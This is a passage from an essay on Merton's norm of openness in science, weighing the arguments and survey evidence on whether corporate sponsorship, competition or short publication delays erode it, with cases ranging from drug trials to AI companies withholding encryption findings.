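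The Cryptography Incident Review Group asked AI companies what they had tried, which systems had resisted attack and how much effort they had spent on each. Companies have little security reason to hide this information. People trust an encryption method because many capable attackers have failed to break it, so a failed attack is evidence in the method's favour. Anthropic reported that it had found no improved attack on one family of lattice systems, and the group treated this as meaningful support for them. But readers can't check a failed attack by following the mathematics, as they can with a successful one, so it is convincing only if the company describes how hard it tried.

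## What the evidence means for the norm of openness

Anthropic and OpenAI said they withheld their findings about encryption to protect the public. Boots, which had a drug's sales to protect, withheld Betty Dong's findings. Both count as breaches of the openness norm as Merton stated it, because he treated all secrecy as the opposite of common ownership. Some scholars think sponsorship weakens the norm, while others think company work and open science strengthen each other. Others consider a short delay acceptable in return for extra research, and some doubt that scientists ever followed the norm.

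### Sponsorship wears the norm away

Sheldon Krimsky, who taught environmental policy at Tufts University, argued for decades that company money changes what scientists expect of one another. In 1979 the journal *Nature* invited him to debate the biologist David Baltimore. Krimsky predicted "a demise in scientific integrity" wherever companies unduly influenced research, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Sheldon Krimsky on Conflicts of Interest in Science*. Baltimore saw nothing wrong with universities supplying industry with technical expertise. Krimsky's later book, *Science in the Private Interest*, described "significant changes in the culture, norms, and values of academic science" (quoted in Schulte zu Berge, 2007).

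The argument is that scientists share because others share with them. If a sponsor pays some of them to delay sharing, their colleagues get less in return and have less reason to share, until delay seems normal. *Filthy lucre that sullies the integrity of the lab* (2004), a Times Higher Education review of Krimsky's book, puts the loss of collegiality first among the harms.

The best evidence is that scientists with company money reported far more trade secrets than those without it. That gap shows what scientists did under contract, but the surveys that found it did not ask what they thought they owed their colleagues. Tufts Journal's *Science for sale* traces Krimsky's book to a pollution investigation rather than a contract. In 1979, he and his students investigated whether the chemical company W.R. Grace had polluted wells in a Massachusetts town. A vice-president of the company went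 to the university's president to try to stop their report, which a company can do whether or not it funds any research.

Younger scientists seem to believe in openness as much as older ones do, whereas we would expect them to believe in it less if sponsorship were weakening the norm. In *Why researchers cut corners*, Brooker (2026) surveyed 3,050 researchers, mostly in Europe, in late 2024. They rated how often researchers ought to act in line with several of Merton's norms, from 1 for "never" to 5 for "always". Support for sharing averaged 4.00 among both early-career and retired researchers, and was almost the same in the groups in between. The respondents were volunteers, and the questions about sharing did not measure one attitude very consistently, so the survey could have missed a modest decline.

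Krimsky's supporters can reply that commercial habits have spread to scientists of all ages, including those without sponsors, whose trade secrecy has more than doubled since 1985. That may be true, but it would make the claim much harder to test because there would be no unaffected group for comparison.

### Company work and open science strengthen each other

Markus Perkmann and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion in two reviews covering thirty years of research on "academic engagement", which includes joint research, contract research and consulting. *What, Me Worry?* reports that they describe engagement as complementary to research and likely to make academics more productive. The reasoning is that companies bring money, equipment and new problems, and academics publish much of what they learn, so each side has more to work with.

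Studies in these reviews found that academics who worked with companies published more, especially if they chose their partners carefully. Moderate engagement also improved their reputation among colleagues and their chances of winning public grants. Heavy engagement damaged their reputation, because colleagues began to see them as industry researchers rather than academics.

Companies prefer productive scientists, so some of the extra papers would have appeared anyway, and counting papers does not reveal results that a sponsor withheld. The Eurostars study partly addresses the first problem, since it compared applicants of similar quality and found no clear fall in output. In 2019, Perkmann and two colleagues also described organisations that let academics work with companies while protecting academic norms. Openness can apparently survive a company's involvement if someone works to protect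 it.

The reviews also leave out "commercialisation", meaning patents and start-up companies, which is a large part of the problem. In the 1997 survey of American life scientists, commercialising one's own research was much more strongly linked to long delays than having a research relationship with a company.

### Why the two literatures disagree

The philosopher Bennett Holman wrote *What, Me Worry?* because philosophers of science mostly find company funding corrosive, while research-policy scholars mostly approve of it. He compared a review of each literature, one of them his own. Each review cited more than 100 works, and no work appeared in both.

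Research-policy scholars, who mostly work in economics departments and business schools, study hundreds or thousands of academics at once. They cannot judge each paper, so they count papers and rank the journals. Holman illustrates the weakness of these measures with the main trial of remdesivir, a Covid-19 drug. The US government paid for most of the trial, but employees of the drug's maker, Gilead, joined discussions of its design. The results appeared in a leading journal and collected more than 500 citations in three months, so the trial was very successful by such measures. But its scientific quality depends on other things, such as whether the team was right to stop early and to change the main outcome during the trial.

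Philosophers tend to start with research that went wrong, such as the trials of the painkiller Vioxx or the tobacco industry's studies of smoking, and ask how a company distorted it. They pay little attention to oil exploration or early drug discovery, where a company loses money if the science is wrong, so their choice of cases largely settles their conclusion in advance.

On secrecy, though, the division is less neat than Holman makes it. Economists ran the German survey of publication restrictions and found them because they asked about them, which suggests that the choice of question matters more than the scholar's discipline. Philosophers' cases, by contrast, come from scandals that became public, so they seldom include an ordinary six-month delay.

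Holman suggests that policy scholars and philosophers try their methods on each other's cases. Policy scholars could take a known failure, such as the dangerous heart-rhythm drugs whose makers funded sympathetic researchers and blacklisted critics, and score the faulty studies by number of papers and journal prestige. If the studies score well, the scores are a poor measure of knowledge. Philosophers could study a success, such as the Oxford-AstraZeneca Covid-19 vaccine.

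Policy scholars find that academics who patent publish more, while philosophers argue that patents shut other researchers out. Both could be true if a few patent holders publish a great deal in an area that other researchers avoid. The engineered mice controlled by DuPont fit the idea that patents keep others away, since new researchers entered the field once the restrictions eased.

### A short delay as a fair price

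University contract offices accept delay in exchange for funding whenever they agree to hold a paper for 60 days while a sponsor files a patent. They assume that the company would not otherwise have paid, that a late result is better than none, and that the delay will end. How good this trade is depends on how much of the research would have happened without the sponsor's money.

Suppose a result is equally useful in every month of a useful life of L months, and the sponsor delays it by d months. A project that would have happened without the sponsor loses d months. A project that exists only because of the sponsor provides L − d months that nobody would have had. If p is the share of projects that exist only because of the sponsor, science breaks even when

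p(L − d) = (1 − p)d, which gives p = d/L

| Useful life of a result | Share of extra projects needed for a 60-day delay | Share needed for a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years | 1 in 60 | 1 in 10 |
| Three years | 1 in 18 | 1 in 3 |

The requirement for a 60-day delay is so low that sponsorship probably meets it in most fields. But nobody has measured p, and the Eurostars estimates are too imprecise to settle the question. Registry entries for clinical trials suggest that company involvement can also bring out results that might otherwise not be made public.

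Many real delays, however, are much longer than 60 days. The formula also ignores harm that outlasts a restriction, as happened with Celera's genes, and it treats all results as equally important, though the ones a sponsor most wants to hide may matter most to everyone else. Supporters of the bargain can address long delays by setting a maximum in the contract. They have no such answer for unwelcome results, where the only defensible delay is the time needed to check the work.

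### Scientists who never followed the norm

Merton himself knew that scientists could be secretive and competitive. In *Behavior patterns of scientists*, an essay on James Watson's account of the discovery of DNA's structure, Merton (1968) described scientists racing for priority and extracting data from reluctant or unwitting colleagues.

Ian Mitroff, of the University of Pittsburgh, interviewed 42 leading scientists who studied the Moon rocks from the Apollo missions, speaking to them repeatedly over three and a half years. In *Norms and Counter-Norms in a Select Group of the Apollo Moon Scientists* (1974), he proposed an opposite for each of Merton's norms. The opposite of common ownership is "solitariness", in which discoverers keep control of their findings and secrecy is "a necessary moral act" (quoted in Gilmore, 2023, *Scientific norms and counter-norms*). Mitroff thought that science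 needs both norms and counter-norms, and Davis (2007) quotes his view that science would probably collapse if any one norm went unrestrained.

His interviews were mainly about how stubbornly scientists defended their favourite theories, so they are better evidence about bias than about secrecy. Later surveys asked about secrecy directly. Bray and von Storch (2014), in *The Normative Orientations of Climate Scientists*, surveyed a field with few patents and no direct profit to protect. Their 286 respondents strongly supported sharing data and materials, but disagreed widely about whether they could keep early findings secret to be sure of the credit. Only about 7 per cent of the scientists contacted replied. Bray and von Storch also cite a British survey in which 21 per cent of natural scientists said they were secretive about work in progress.

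Competition seems to be the main cause. In *Normative dissonance in science* (2007), a survey of 3,247 American scientists with public funding, respondents on average thought their colleagues broke the norms more than they kept them, especially in competitive fields. Anderson, Ronning and colleagues held focus groups with 51 scientists for *The Perverse Effects of Competition on Scientists’ Work and Relationships* (2007) and heard that competition had reduced open sharing. Levin and colleagues found that fear of losing a discovery to rivals was more common among biologists working on humans and animals than among plant scientists, whose field is less crowded.

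The evidence shows that much secrecy would remain if universities refused all company money, and that giving scientists credit for partial results might reduce it more than stricter contracts would. Sponsors may still do harm, because a company-funded scientist can have both a rival and a restrictive contract. Scientists also don't treat secrecy as a duty equal to openness. In an American survey that Bray and von Storch summarise, they supported the counter-norms much less than Merton's norms.

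### Three cases

The first case is a paper delayed for 60 days while the sponsor files a patent. The fair-price argument fits this case best, because the delay has a reason and an end date, after which everyone can read the whole paper. Krimsky sees the delay as a step towards something worse, but universities' limits on such delays have hardly lengthened since 1989. Mitroff's counter-norms would excuse the delay, but also a much longer one. Even 60 days would be too long if the finding affected patients' treatment now, or if a student needed the paper to get a job.

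Patenting does not require a sponsor to hold back an unfavourable result for a year, and the people harmed by the delay, such as patients taking the drug, did not agree to the contract. Krimsky's argument fits this case best, since the harm comes from the sponsor's interest in what the paper says. The paper would still count in full on Perkmann's measures, but a year late. The sponsor may sincerely think the study is flawed, but it can publish its criticism alongside the paper.

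Competition explains little about why undesired results are delayed, although researchers also withhold results that are inconvenient to them. *Investigating the links between questionable research practices, scientific norms and organisational culture* (Brooker and Allum, 2024) lists eight questionable practices, including choosing not to report findings that contradict one's own theory. In the 2006 survey, American life scientists with company funding reported far more long delays to undesired results than those without it.

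None of the four arguments fits well when a finding could endanger people, such as a practical attack on widely used encryption. Mitroff's comes closest, because he accepted that openness needs restraint and that silence can be a duty. But the silence he described protects the discoverer's control, whereas here it has to protect other people. The fair-price argument requires an end date, which is hard to set when the danger may last for years. Krimsky's argument gives reason for suspicion, since a company that cites safety may also be guarding a trade secret. A defensible rule would need an outside body that knows the finding and can overrule the company on when to publish, which none of the four arguments includes.

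### Broken or changed

Counting delayed papers cannot show whether scientists still think delay is wrong, and so are breaking the norm of openness, or no longer think so, in which case the norm has changed. To see whether scientists held a norm, Merton looked for their indignation when it was broken. Bray and von Storch cite the sociologist Émile Durkheim for a similar test, in which the outrage at a breach shows how much the norm matters.

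By that test, scientists still believe that nobody should hide unwelcome results. Knoll's president apologised in print for blocking Dong's paper, and medical editors responded to such disputes with new rules. Scientists' view of delay is less clear. Universities state their 60-day waits in public guides, and the climate scientists disagreed about secrecy before publication. Johnson, in *A New Reward System in Academic Science*, concluded from interviews with 61 American academics that commercial work had brought new norms as well as new rewards into universities. Hillmert, in *The “Normative Structure” of Social Science*, sees the opposite trend among social scientists, who have never fully practised Merton's principles but increasingly recognise them.

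Existing surveys are too vague to show whether scientists make an exception to the norm of openness for sponsors. In the 2021 survey that Brooker and Allum analysed, with 39,699 respondents, only a small majority clearly supported the statement that researchers should "openly share new findings with colleagues". People who accept a year's delay and people who object to a week's could both agree with that statement. A better survey would describe a particular paper, held for two months, a year or permanently, and vary at random whether a company, a ministry or the author wanted the delay. If scientists excused a company for a delay that they condemned in an author, they would be making an exception for sponsors.

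A scientist who has signed a restrictive contract may then decide that such contracts are acceptable. Mitroff, in *On the Fundamental Importance of the Social Psychology of Research*, conceded that many of the reasons his scientists gave for being partisan were "outright rationalizations". A study would therefore have to question the same people before their first company contract and again several years later, along with similar people who never signed one. If the first group delayed more papers but still disapproved of delay, they would be breaking the norm. If their disapproval faded and the other group's did not, sponsorship would have changed the norm, as Krimsky feared. If disapproval faded in both groups, that would suggest another cause, such as competition or universities' own commercial plans.

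Recording researchers' beliefs would not be enough. In Brooker's survey, researchers who strongly supported sharing reported only slightly fewer questionable practices than others, and the difference could be chance. The study should also record how colleagues react to a delayed paper, for instance whether they complain or stop sharing in return, and whether the authors admit to the delay.

Non-scientists also have expectations about openness. Schug, Bilandzic and Kinnebrock (2025), in *Endorsement of scientific norms among non-scientists*, surveyed 1,007 people in Germany, whose support for openness in science averaged 5.35 on a scale from 1 to 7. Even if researchers come to accept a year's delay as normal, many of the patients who volunteer for their trials will probably still expect prompt results. The consent forms in the Danish trials did not warn participants that results might be delayed.
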